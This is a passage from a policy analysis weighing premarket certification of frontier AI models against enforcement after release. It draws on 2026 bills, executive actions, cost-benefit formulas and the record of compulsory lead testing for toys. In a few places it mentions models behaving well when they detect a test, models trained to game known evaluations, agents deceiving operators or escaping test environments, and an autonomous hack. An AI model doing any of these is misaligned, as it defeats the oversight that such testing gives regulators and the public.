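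When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework partly addresses that charge by covering only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. But on Shavell's argument, companies with few assets have the least to lose from a lawsuit, so the framework would exempt some of the companies that lawsuits deter least. This exemption is tolerable only as long as small companies can't afford to build dangerous models.

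OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI was ready to do the work. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. This is less than premarket certification, because a model could fail the evaluation and still be released.

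In a post by Lehane, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including common testing and independent assessment, but not for a law that would keep a failed model off the market. Stanciuc (2026), citing that post in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported in September that OpenAI wanted Congress to require "evaluation gates" before deployment. However, the gate described in the post is one that OpenAI set for itself, to check its Astra model before wider use inside the company.

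Members of both parties in Congress support checks before release. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before the most powerful models reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models carried out a hack autonomously, more lawmakers began pressing for mandatory testing, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. In an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. Schiff, who in September had dismissed voluntary commitments as unenforceable, went further than most in December with the MONITOR Act.

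### The objection that no agreed test exists

Laboratories that test toys for lead have an agreed limit and test method, but nothing comparable exists for judging whether an AI model is safe. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's plan and finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Khan argues that evaluators have not agreed on methods even for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop some of these methods later, working with the companies it would measure. Hyperdimensional adds that any federal standard might soon be out of date.

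Amodei accepts that this objection was right in 2023 and 2024. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a testing law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. Amodei argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding tests. His argument is fairly convincing for hacking, where evaluators can see whether a model finds and exploits real weaknesses in software, but much less so for loss of control, where a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

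Other supporters would develop the testing system while using it. Anthropic admits that there is no mature field of independent evaluators. Under its framework, developers would test their own models and, within six months of a law's passage, hire an outside evaluator to examine the results. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the standards and update them as risks changed. Different testers would handle different hazards. An aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

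Drug regulation gives this approach some support. When Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" in 1962, it left the details to the FDA, which spelled them out in regulations in 1970. But medical researchers had been using randomized trials since the 1940s. Evaluators of frontier models have no equally trusted method of testing for the hazards that worry them most.

Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release. On that view, a certificate would record that a model had passed tests for specific dangers, much as a toy's certificate lists the rules it meets. Such tests can be worth having even if they miss a lot, because a model that gives working help with a biological weapon has failed even if experts disagree about what a safe model would look like. Passing would be much weaker evidence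 than failing, and the public might easily read too much into a certificate.

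## The case for enforcement after release

If passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, a government may do better to let developers release their models, watch what happens and act against those who cause harm. Supporters of this approach argue that regulators know too little in advance to write the right test, and that many harms appear only in use. They also argue that lawsuits and penalties affect every choice a developer makes, including those a test doesn't measure. And when a regulator wrongly keeps a good product off the market, the public never finds out how useful it would have been.

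### Knowing too little to write the test

In May 2026, when the White House was considering formal approval of new models, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against the idea in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). Lyons distinguishes risk, which has a probability that someone can estimate, from uncertainty, which does not. A drug is a fixed chemical, so a trial can measure how often it harms patients, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and on what its users ask. Lyons points out that developers have full access to their own models and still can't stop them from hallucinating, or stating falsehoods as fact. He thinks a government program is unlikely to do better and that its certificate would create "a false sense of security".

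Hallucination is a poor example, because a tester can find out whether a model can break into a computer network without predicting everything it will write. Lyons's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody has thought of. Laboratories test toys for lead because doctors have known for decades that lead harms children. Amodei's admission that a testing law in 2023 might have missed the real dangers of AI supports Lyons on this point.

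The Fable model that the government restricted in June had already been through a kind of official check. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe, according to Londoño (2026) in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Outsiders then found ways around its guardrails. Although the check was informal and this is the company's account of it, the episode fits the claim that the public will try things that testers did not.

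Lyons expects each lawsuit to show which abilities, uses or design choices injured someone, and industry standards to develop from the results. Lyons admits that this would be slower and messier than licensing. It should work well for frequent, limited harms, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, but much less well for a disaster that may happen only once.

Enforcement also needs experts. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that there can be no real enforcement if everyone able to audit an AI system works for the regulated companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the administration has gutted federal agencies. Investigators do have an easier task than certifiers in one respect, because they have to explain one event that happened rather than anticipate every event that might.

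### Acting on every choice a firm makes

A lead test gives a toy company a reason to keep lead out of its paint, but no reason to look for hazards that the rules don't mention. A company that must pay for any injury its toys cause has a reason to do both. Similarly, a developer that faced tests only for hacking and biological weapons might pass them but neglect other precautions, such as answering reports of abuse quickly or choosing carefully which customers can use its strongest model. Developers make many of these choices after release, when they would already have their certificates.

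How much liability changes a developer's behavior depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which usually means identifying a precaution it should have taken. Few victims know enough about a model to do that. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has to work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost. Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a careful company may carry on too much of a dangerous activity under negligence, because it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability gives it a reason to do less.

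Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, relies partly on existing law. In *Sen. Cruz*, a September 2025 statement from the committee, he noted that judges already apply negligence, contract and consumer-protection law to AI, and that anything illegal without AI is still illegal with it. That is true, but it does not settle who pays. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's records, the criminal has broken the law, but the hospital may struggle to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime.

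A House Democrat circulated a draft in October 2026 that would help people sue developers for harm from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The government could also enforce a duty of care without a lawsuit. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could then act against a careless developer before anyone got hurt, without writing a test for each model.

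### Why regulators may refuse too often

When an official approves a harmful product, the victims can be identified, newspapers report their injuries and Congress holds hearings. But people usually never find out that a product the official refused would have helped them. In *Free to Choose* (1980), the economists Milton and Rose Friedman argued that this difference makes drug regulators too cautious, however able and well-meaning they are.

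Suppose an agency believes that a model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in harm and will otherwise bring $100 million in benefits. The expected harm is $50 million and the expected benefit is $95 million, so the public gains from its release. But an official who expects full blame for the harm, and blame for only a tenth of any lost benefit, will weigh $50 million against $9.5 million and refuse to approve it.

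In general, let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* its size, *B* the benefit if all goes well, and *k* the share of a lost benefit that the official expects to be blamed for. Release is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, but the official approves only if *k* × (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. With the same harm and benefit as before, the public gains from release if the chance of harm is below about 9%, but the official approves only if it is below 1%.

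The classic evidence is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress began requiring proof in 1962 that they worked. Peltzman attributed most of the drop to the law. But the decline had begun before the law passed, and the FDA's later review of older drugs suggests that many of the drugs that never reached the market would have been useless.

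The blame problem is smaller for a toy laboratory, which has little discretion because it compares a measurement with a fixed limit. But blame can still affect the officials who set the limit. In 2011 the CPSC lowered the limit for lead in the body of a children's product from 300 to 100 ppm. Nancy Nord, one of two commissioners who opposed the majority's approach to the CPSIA, later complained to Congress that the commission had rejected a staff suggestion for some relief for manufacturers that was "unlikely to result in any adverse health effects". Fear of blame would explain the rejection, but so would a sincere reading of the act, which told the agency to adopt the lower limit unless it was technologically infeasible.

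Refusals are also easier to see when they affect a famous company's next model. Altman announced the restriction on GPT-5.6 the day it began, and it lasted 12 days. The hidden losses are more likely to come from companies that never start. Lyons argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a startup can, and notes that Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Cruz made a similar charge against big technology companies in an earlier Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

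Cruz has also blamed "heavy-handed prior approval" for Europe's lack of large technology companies. The American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993, and America's is now more than 50% larger, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. This gap is weak evidence against approval rules, because EU law since 2000 has generally barred member states from requiring prior authorization for online services. Europe's internet companies must therefore have fallen behind mainly for other reasons.

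### Permission as a political favor

An official who can grant permission to release a model can ask for something in return. The Center for American Progress describes several ways a president could abuse secret control over releases. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it a powerful new model before an election, while the Democrats waited. It could hold back one company's model and clear the model of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Or it could secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users.

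The Center presents these only as possibilities. It bases its suspicion on the administration's record, including an executive order against "woke AI" and a court fight, under way since February, over the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Adam Conner, who wrote the critique, objects to secret executive control but still favors legislation. Conner wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of that power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The critique therefore supports a public law with limits more than leaving releases alone.

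Londoño is more hostile to licensing and thinks an agency that decides which models are safe enough will tend to favor the companies it regulates and punish those that politicians dislike. Londoño finds this especially worrying for a product that produces speech. Yet Londoño thinks the current arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA must at least give technical reasons under rules set by Congress, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Londoño also asks Congress for a statute.

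Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, similarly moved from criticism to legislation. In August, he and four colleagues criticized the administration's opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September, he asked the Senate to pass the bill that would have required 45 days' access to new models and created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set binding standards.

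Cruz blocked it. He objected that it gave the board and the department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He has been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, so he does not oppose every federal rule. But in late September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled.

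Officials can abuse enforcement powers too, and the export controls on Anthropic came after release. The better argument for enforcement is that an official normally has to accuse a company of something and defend the accusation before a judge, whereas under licensing an official can hurt a company by doing nothing. Anthropic lacked that protection because the Commerce Department needed only a letter to impose the controls. A published standard can also protect companies, since an importer whose paint contains 40 ppm of lead can pass a 90 ppm test whether or not the president favors the company.

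### Nord's alternative for children's products

Supporters of enforcement can accept some testing before sale. Nord (2012), who was acting chairman of the CPSC during the 2007 recalls, argued in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* that the agency had read the CPSIA too broadly when it required outside laboratories to do all the testing of children's products, including repeat tests. Nord thought this cost too much, especially for small firms, and wanted the amount of testing to depend on the risk.

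Under Nord's proposals, a company could do its own periodic tests and rely on factory controls, unless the agency decided that a particular rule needed an outside laboratory. Products already known to comply could skip some or all outside periodic tests. Suppliers with good records could qualify as trusted vendors. Nord also wanted limits based on how much lead can dissolve out of a product, which is closer to what a child might absorb than the total amount inside it. The importer of the wooden train might still send the red paint to a laboratory but check the axles itself.

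Anne Northup, another Republican commissioner, went further in *Testimony of Anne M. Northup* (2011), asking Congress to abolish the general requirement for outside testing and let the CPSC impose it only where a specific product or material posed a risk. She said work on the new law had delayed safety standards for cigarette lighters, table saws and portable generators. An AI regulator with few qualified evaluators could face the same problem if it had to examine every minor update.

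Nord's approach depends on knowing where the risk is, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators know too little in advance. In early 2007, an established brand of wooden train might well have looked safe enough for a trusted-vendor program. A good record is even less reassuring for AI, because a developer's next model may have dangerous abilities that its last one lacked. Sorting models by capability makes more sense, and the main bills in Congress already focus on the most advanced models or the largest developers.

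### Harms too large or too fast for later action

A lawsuit comes too late if a model has already helped someone start a pandemic, and the threat of being sued does little to deter a developer that could never pay the damages. Defenders of enforcement propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and emergency stop powers to address these problems.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts already treat blasting with explosives. Courts would also award punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident came from a failure that could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

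Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. A developer with $10 billion in assets could leave $90 billion of the larger loss unpaid, an expected shortfall of $90 million. Because the smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, a court would have to add $900 million in punitive damages to it to cover that shortfall. The developer's expected bill would then equal the expected harm.

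The court would need to estimate the odds of the catastrophe, which Lyons thinks nobody can do. The Supreme Court also suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in this example is nine times the compensation, so a slightly more likely catastrophe would raise it to ten times or more. The method also fails if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

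Compulsory insurance would help when a developer has too little money to pay damages. Insurers would also have reason to inspect models and charge careless developers more. But if developers had to get insurance before releasing a model, insurers would be doing much of what a certifier does. Insurers also exclude or cap losses they can't afford. American nuclear plants must carry liability insurance, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their operators' liability, and the plants also need a government licence.

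The power to shut down a model would let regulators act quickly after release. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to do this in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsors cited the autonomous hack of Hugging Face, an AI startup, by OpenAI's models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the power as covering systems that the department considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Officials could therefore act before the harm happened, which makes the power more useful but also gives them some of the discretion that critics of licensing fear.

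A shutdown order works only if someone notices the danger in time, and it cannot take back weapon instructions that a user has already saved. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so enforcement for these models has to work mainly by deterring developers from publishing dangerous ones.

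## Positions in between, and the points on which the dispute turns

Three arrangements fall between full licensing and enforcement alone: compulsory audits that cannot stop a release, staged release to growing groups of users, and unrestricted release backed by a government power to stop a model. The main difference from licensing is that a model normally comes out unless someone acts to stop it, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

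### Compulsory audits without a veto

An audit rule uses an outside examiner, as certification does, to look for problems without waiting for an accident. Developers can still release models without prior approval and face penalties if they break the rules, as they would under post-market enforcement.

The original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act hold this position. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It grew out of the June draft. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, distinguished that draft from licensing because the draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model's release.

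The July bill would apply its audit duties only to companies that spend heavily on AI. A company would need a yearly compliance audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also need a licensed verifier if its revenue passed $5 billion and its spending passed $10 billion. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, argued that these thresholds would let smaller innovators build products instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

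The weakness is that a developer might ignore an unfavorable audit. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) found this gap in the June draft. The regulator could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear whether the company had to fix anything the auditor found.

The July text partly closes the gap. It requires the regulator to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier checked turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers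 would therefore have good reason to write down every doubt, which might produce long reports in which the serious warnings are hard to find.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still left the developer, which profits from a release, to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model.

Bullock nevertheless supports federal audits, largely because federal regulators can write detailed rules and need time to build expertise. California's law lacks such rules. Bullock reports that xAI complies with it by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Bullock opposed the June draft as written because it would have overridden too many state laws, but said that replacing only state audit and disclosure rules with federal ones would be a reasonable compromise.

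*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes adding a licence to the audit. Approved private auditors would test every frontier model against standards from a neutral technical body, and a government agency would issue the licence. The standards would cover only cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. If the agency did not act within a set time, the audit would count as approved.

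Beier and MacCarthy take that last feature from merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a large merger must notify antitrust officials and usually wait 30 days. If the officials neither object nor ask for more information, the merger can go ahead. The same rule for AI would stop an agency from blocking a model by failing to review it. But an agency with too few experts would let models through without review, and the public might take the resulting licence as proof that the agency had checked them.

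Beier and MacCarthy describe audits and licensing together as an "emerging consensus", citing the June draft and the Illinois law. Neither the draft nor the law requires a licence, so any consensus extends only to audits.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes instead that the government do the checking at first, because no private market of independent assessors yet exists, and hand the work over gradually if one develops. The government would approve the private assessors and always keep its own power to act. This avoids licensing verifiers before anyone knows how to judge them, but it requires the government to hire the experts first.

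### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens, and then releases it to a larger one. This resembles certification because most of the public has to wait, and enforcement because the evidence comes from people using the product.

Drug companies test in stages before approval. A first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, and the last stage may involve several thousand. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, looking for misuse between releases. When it published the largest version, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

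The June executive order is a mild form of staged release, with the government as the first group. It asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). OpenAI's 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 added a group of selected partners. Sexton's plan would also stage release, giving defenders of critical infrastructure early access so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

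A larger preview is more likely to reveal a dangerous behavior. If one user in 10,000 would encounter the behavior, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − 0.9999^*n*, or about 3% for a preview of 300 people and 95% for one of 30,000. This calculation assumes that the early users resemble the later ones. A preview limited to trusted companies includes few criminals, so it may reveal accidental failures but miss the deliberate misuse that worries governments most.

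Staging works best for hosted models, because the developer can go back a stage, which it cannot do after publishing the weights.

### Free release with a power to stop

The FRONTIER Act would combine audits with an emergency power. Section 8 of the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgment and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

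This is faster than a mandatory toy recall, but it gives a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and no federal official could use another power to restrict a model on the same grounds. Beier and MacCarthy also want Congress to tie export controls to the standards in any new AI law, because otherwise an administration could ignore the law and send another letter. Even with Section 8 in force, an administration might claim that its next letter had different grounds.

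An emergency power is normally a form of enforcement, because the developer needs no permission to release a model. But Section 8 would also cover development and internal use, so the Secretary could stop a model that nobody outside the company had seen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which can exist before any harm occurs. A cautious Secretary might conclude that any capable model with weak safeguards presents such a risk today. The power would then come close to a veto over releases, though the government would still have to act first and defend its decision.

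The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Without that ability, a company could not carry out a stop order.

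### The dispute as a calculation

The calculation compares enforcement alone with enforcement plus a compulsory test before release. The values below are invented to show how the terms interact.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a release carries a severe hazard | 1% |
| *H* | Harm from the hazard if nobody intervenes | $100 billion |
| *r* | Share of that harm that action after release prevents | 0.2 |
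| *s* | Chance that the test catches the hazard | 0.5 |
| *T* | Cost of testing | $20 million |
| *D* | Cost of delay | $100 million |
| *f* | Chance of wrongly blocking a safe model | 5% |
| *B* | Benefit lost by wrongly blocking it | $2 billion |

With enforcement alone, the expected harm is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*, or the chance of a hazard multiplied by the harm that later action fails to prevent. The test removes a share *s* of this. Certification is therefore worth adding when:

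*s* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > *T* + *D* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *B*

The factor (1 − *p*) appears on the right because a regulator can wrongly block only a safe model.

With these numbers, enforcement alone leaves an expected harm of $800 million, and the test removes half of it, a gain of $400 million. The costs are $20 million for testing, $100 million for delay and $99 million for wrongly blocked models, or $219 million in all. Certification is therefore better than enforcement alone, and would remain so if the test caught anything more than about 27% of hazards.

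If action after release prevented 90% of the harm instead of 20%, the gain from the same test would fall to $50 million, and certification would cost more than four times what it saved. Even a perfect test would save only $100 million, still less than the cost of certification. With the other numbers unchanged, certification costs more than it saves once later action prevents more than about 56% of the harm.

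Two people who agree about how good the tests are could therefore still disagree about certification, because one expects a stop order to arrive in time and the other does not. The answer can also differ between two releases of the same model, because *r* may be high while the model is hosted and close to zero once the developer has published the weights.

The middle positions change particular terms. A power to stop raises *r*, which makes a test before release less valuable. Staged release also raises *r*, because fewer people have the model when a problem appears, though everyone still waiting bears some of the burden of delay. An automatic approval date limits *D*.

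An audit without a veto can avoid compulsory delay, but it helps only if the developer acts on the warnings. Suppose the developer acts on the same share, *a*, of correct warnings and false alarms. The audit then gains *a* × $400 million from the correct warnings, loses *a* × $99 million through the false alarms and costs $20 million. Certification's net benefit is $181 million greater than that of enforcement alone, so the audit does better than certification if the developer acts on more than about two-thirds of the warnings. This assumes that the auditor tests the model itself and finishes before release, which a yearly review of the company may not do.

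### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the chance of a hazard as fixed, but companies change their behavior when they expect a test or a lawsuit. If developers built safer models because they expected a test, and this lowered *p* from 1% to 0.8%, the gain from certification would rise from $400 million to $480 million. Testing might also help even if it caught nothing, if every company fixed its model beforehand.

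Developers could also train a model to do well on the known tests, which would then catch fewer hazards while the pass rate improved. A duty to report dangerous findings gives a company some reason not to look for them, unless the law also specifies what the company must look for.

False confidence works against certification too. A hospital might give a certified model access to systems it would otherwise have kept separate, or a developer might cut its own safety work once it knew how to pass. In the example, certification would lose its whole advantage if it made developers careless enough to raise the chance of a hazard from 1% to about 1.45%, a small change that would be very hard to detect.

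The most serious problem is that nobody knows *p* or *H* accurately. If the true chance of a hazard were 0.1%, the gain in the example would be $40 million, far less than the cost of certification. If it were 10%, the gain would be $4 billion, far more than the cost. Competent people could hold either view about a new model. An estimate made by multiplying two guesses is no more reliable than the guesses, and the verifiers under the July FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty.

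The formula also doesn't account for who bears the costs and the harm. The developer pays for most of the testing and bears some of the cost of delay, while victims and taxpayers bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Shavell's argument about companies with limited assets implies that a developer may therefore oppose a test that is well worth having for everyone else.

### Five questions for the children's-product record

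The experience with toys cannot supply *p* or *H* for an AI model. It can show how compulsory testing affects the other terms when companies, laboratories and regulators have to live with it. Five questions matter most:

1. Does compulsory testing reduce violations? If it does, companies may be making safer products because they expect the test, a benefit that the simple formula misses.
2. Which hazards does the test catch? There is a separate *s* for each hazard, and it can be close to one for lead in paint and zero for a danger that the rules don't mention.
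3. What does testing cost? The answer includes laboratory fees, delay and the harmless products that small firms stop making.
4. Can the tester be trusted? A good method catches little if the laboratory wants to please the company that pays it, so *s* depends on the laboratory's incentives as well as its instruments.
5. How well does action after release work? A recall prevents harm only if someone notices the danger, the company responds and families stop using the product, and each failure along the way lowers *r*.

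## Whether recalls and violations fell after testing became compulsory

Recalls of children's products fell by about two-thirds, from 232 in 2007 to 75 in 2014. But the fall began before Congress passed the CPSIA, and part of it only reversed an unusual jump in 2007. By 2022, recalls were back to about 100 a year. The CPSC also found fewer violations of its limits on toxic substances over the past decade, though its officials could not say for certain why.

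### Recalls since 2005

The longest yearly series comes from Kids In Danger, a nonprofit founded by the parents of a toddler who died in a recalled portable crib. It counted the recalls of children's products that the CPSC announced. The table's figures up to 2014 come from *A Decade of Data* (Durrett, 2015), and the later ones from Kids In Danger's *Hidden Hazards* (2023). The column for other products is all recalls minus those of children's products.

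| Year | Recalls of children's products | Recalls of other products | Children's units recalled (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 122 | 207 | 27.9 |
| 2006 | 111 | 207 | 19.0 |
| 2007 | 232 | 216 | 43.7 |
| 2008 | 209 | 185 | 19.0 |
| 2009 | 143 | 203 | 21.1 |
| 2010 | 148 | 207 | 48.6 |
| 2011 | 124 | 186 | 11.6 |
| 2012 | 97 | 249 | 12.3 |
| 2013 | 114 | 179 | 11.2 |
| 2014 | 75 | 221 | 16.8 |
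| 2015 | 68 | 220 | 5.5 |
| 2016 | 76 | 256 | 66.8 |
| 2017 | 93 | 187 | 11.9 |
| 2018 | 52 | 206 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 58 | 183 | 13.8 |
| 2020 | 63 | 193 | 8.8 |
| 2021 | 62 | 157 | 19.1 |
| 2022 | 100 | 193 | 5.6 |

Kids In Danger, which closed in December 2024, counted 101 recalls of children's products for 2023, NBC Chicago reported. The parenting site What to Expect found that recalls of children's products in 2025 were more than double the 2015 number and made up a third of all recalls, according to Deseret News (2026). Product Safety Letter's opinion piece *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026) puts all recalls that year at a record 422. A third of that total would be about 140 recalls of children's products, close to the level of 2009 and 2010.

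Recalls of children's products peaked in the second half of 2007, more than seven months before President Bush signed the CPSIA. The Consumer Federation of America (2008) and its allies counted 84 recalls in the first half of 2007 and 108 in the first half of 2008. Subtracting these from the yearly totals leaves about 148 for the second half of 2007 and 101 for the second half of 2008. After the Thomas & Friends recall, companies and officials were looking hard for lead, and some of the products they found it in had been on sale for years. Once they had cleared that backlog, recalls would probably have fallen somewhat even without a new law.

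The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. Recalls of children's products averaged 99 a year from 2001 to 2006 and 76 a year from 2012 to 2021, a fall of about a quarter rather than two-thirds.

The column for other products gives better evidence that something changed for children's products specifically. Average yearly recalls of children's products fell 42%, from about 117 in 2005–2006 to 67 in 2015–2021, while recalls of other products barely moved, from 207 to 200. If the CPSC had just become less active, both numbers should have fallen. But the CPSIA's stricter limits and its testing rules both applied to children's products, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

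### Lead, and the order in which the tests arrived

Lead recalls fell the most, from 109 recalls of children's products in 2007 (Kids In Danger, *2007*) to an average of 3.5 a year from 2014 to 2019 (Kids In Danger, *Lead in Children's Products*, 2020). They then rose to nine in 2020 and 19 in 2022, the most in a decade. In 2022 there were more recalls for choking and strangulation (29) and for burns and flammability (28) than for lead.

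These categories don't match the laboratory's four checks on the wooden train. Durrett's list of hazards for 2014 has no separate line for phthalates, and it gives the number of choking recalls (19) rather than the number of violations of the small-parts rule.

The CPSC has published its own count for toys, by fiscal year ending in September. The table combines CPSC's *New data shows toy recalls declining, toy injuries increasing* (2010), CPSC's *Toys Safer This Holiday Season Due to Stronger Safety Rules* and, for the last two years, The Toy Book's *CPSC Issues New Report on Toy Safety System Effectiveness*. Where the agency's counts disagree, the cell gives both figures. The last column shows when the main laboratory tests for toys became compulsory in practice.

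| Fiscal year | Toy recalls | Toy recalls for lead | Main outside tests that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 172 | 19 | None |
| 2009 | 50 | 9 or 14 | Lead in paint, small parts |
| 2010 | 44 or 46 | 3 | None |
| 2011 | 34 | 4 | None |
| 2012 | 38 | 3 | Total lead, phthalates, most of the toy standard |
| 2013 | 31 | 0 | Periodic retesting |

Congress had wanted the tests sooner, but the CPSC put off enforcing many of them until the end of 2011. Toy recalls had fallen by 80% by then, and they hardly changed after the remaining tests took effect.

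Compulsory testing for lead in paint and for small parts began in fiscal 2009, the year of the steepest fall. But it applied only to toys made after the rules took effect, in December 2008 and February 2009, and many toys in shops that year were older. The requirement can therefore explain only part of the fall. Some companies may have started testing early to prepare for the rules or to satisfy large retailers, so the law could have had an effect before its deadlines.

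The starting figure of 172 is doubtful too. Gift Shop Magazine's *Toy Recalls Drop 46 Percent* (2008) reports that the CPSC told reporters toy recalls had dropped from 138 in 2007 to 74 in 2008. From 74, the fall to 50 is about a third, not 71%. The agency may have defined a recall or a year differently in the two counts. Consumer Reports' *Still Not Safe* (2013) found 478 recall notices for all products on the CPSC's website for fiscal 2008, but the agency's report gave 563. The CPSC explained that many of the missing recalls involved trivial faults, such as the wrong font on a warning label. If the 172 toy recalls included many of these, the number of dangerous toys fell less than the table suggests.

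### Why a recall count is a poor measure of safety

A recall happens only when a product breaks a rule or has a dangerous defect, and someone finds out. Let *N* be the number of different products on sale, *v* the share with either problem, and *d* the chance that such a product is found and recalled. The expected number of recalls is *N* × *v* × *d*.

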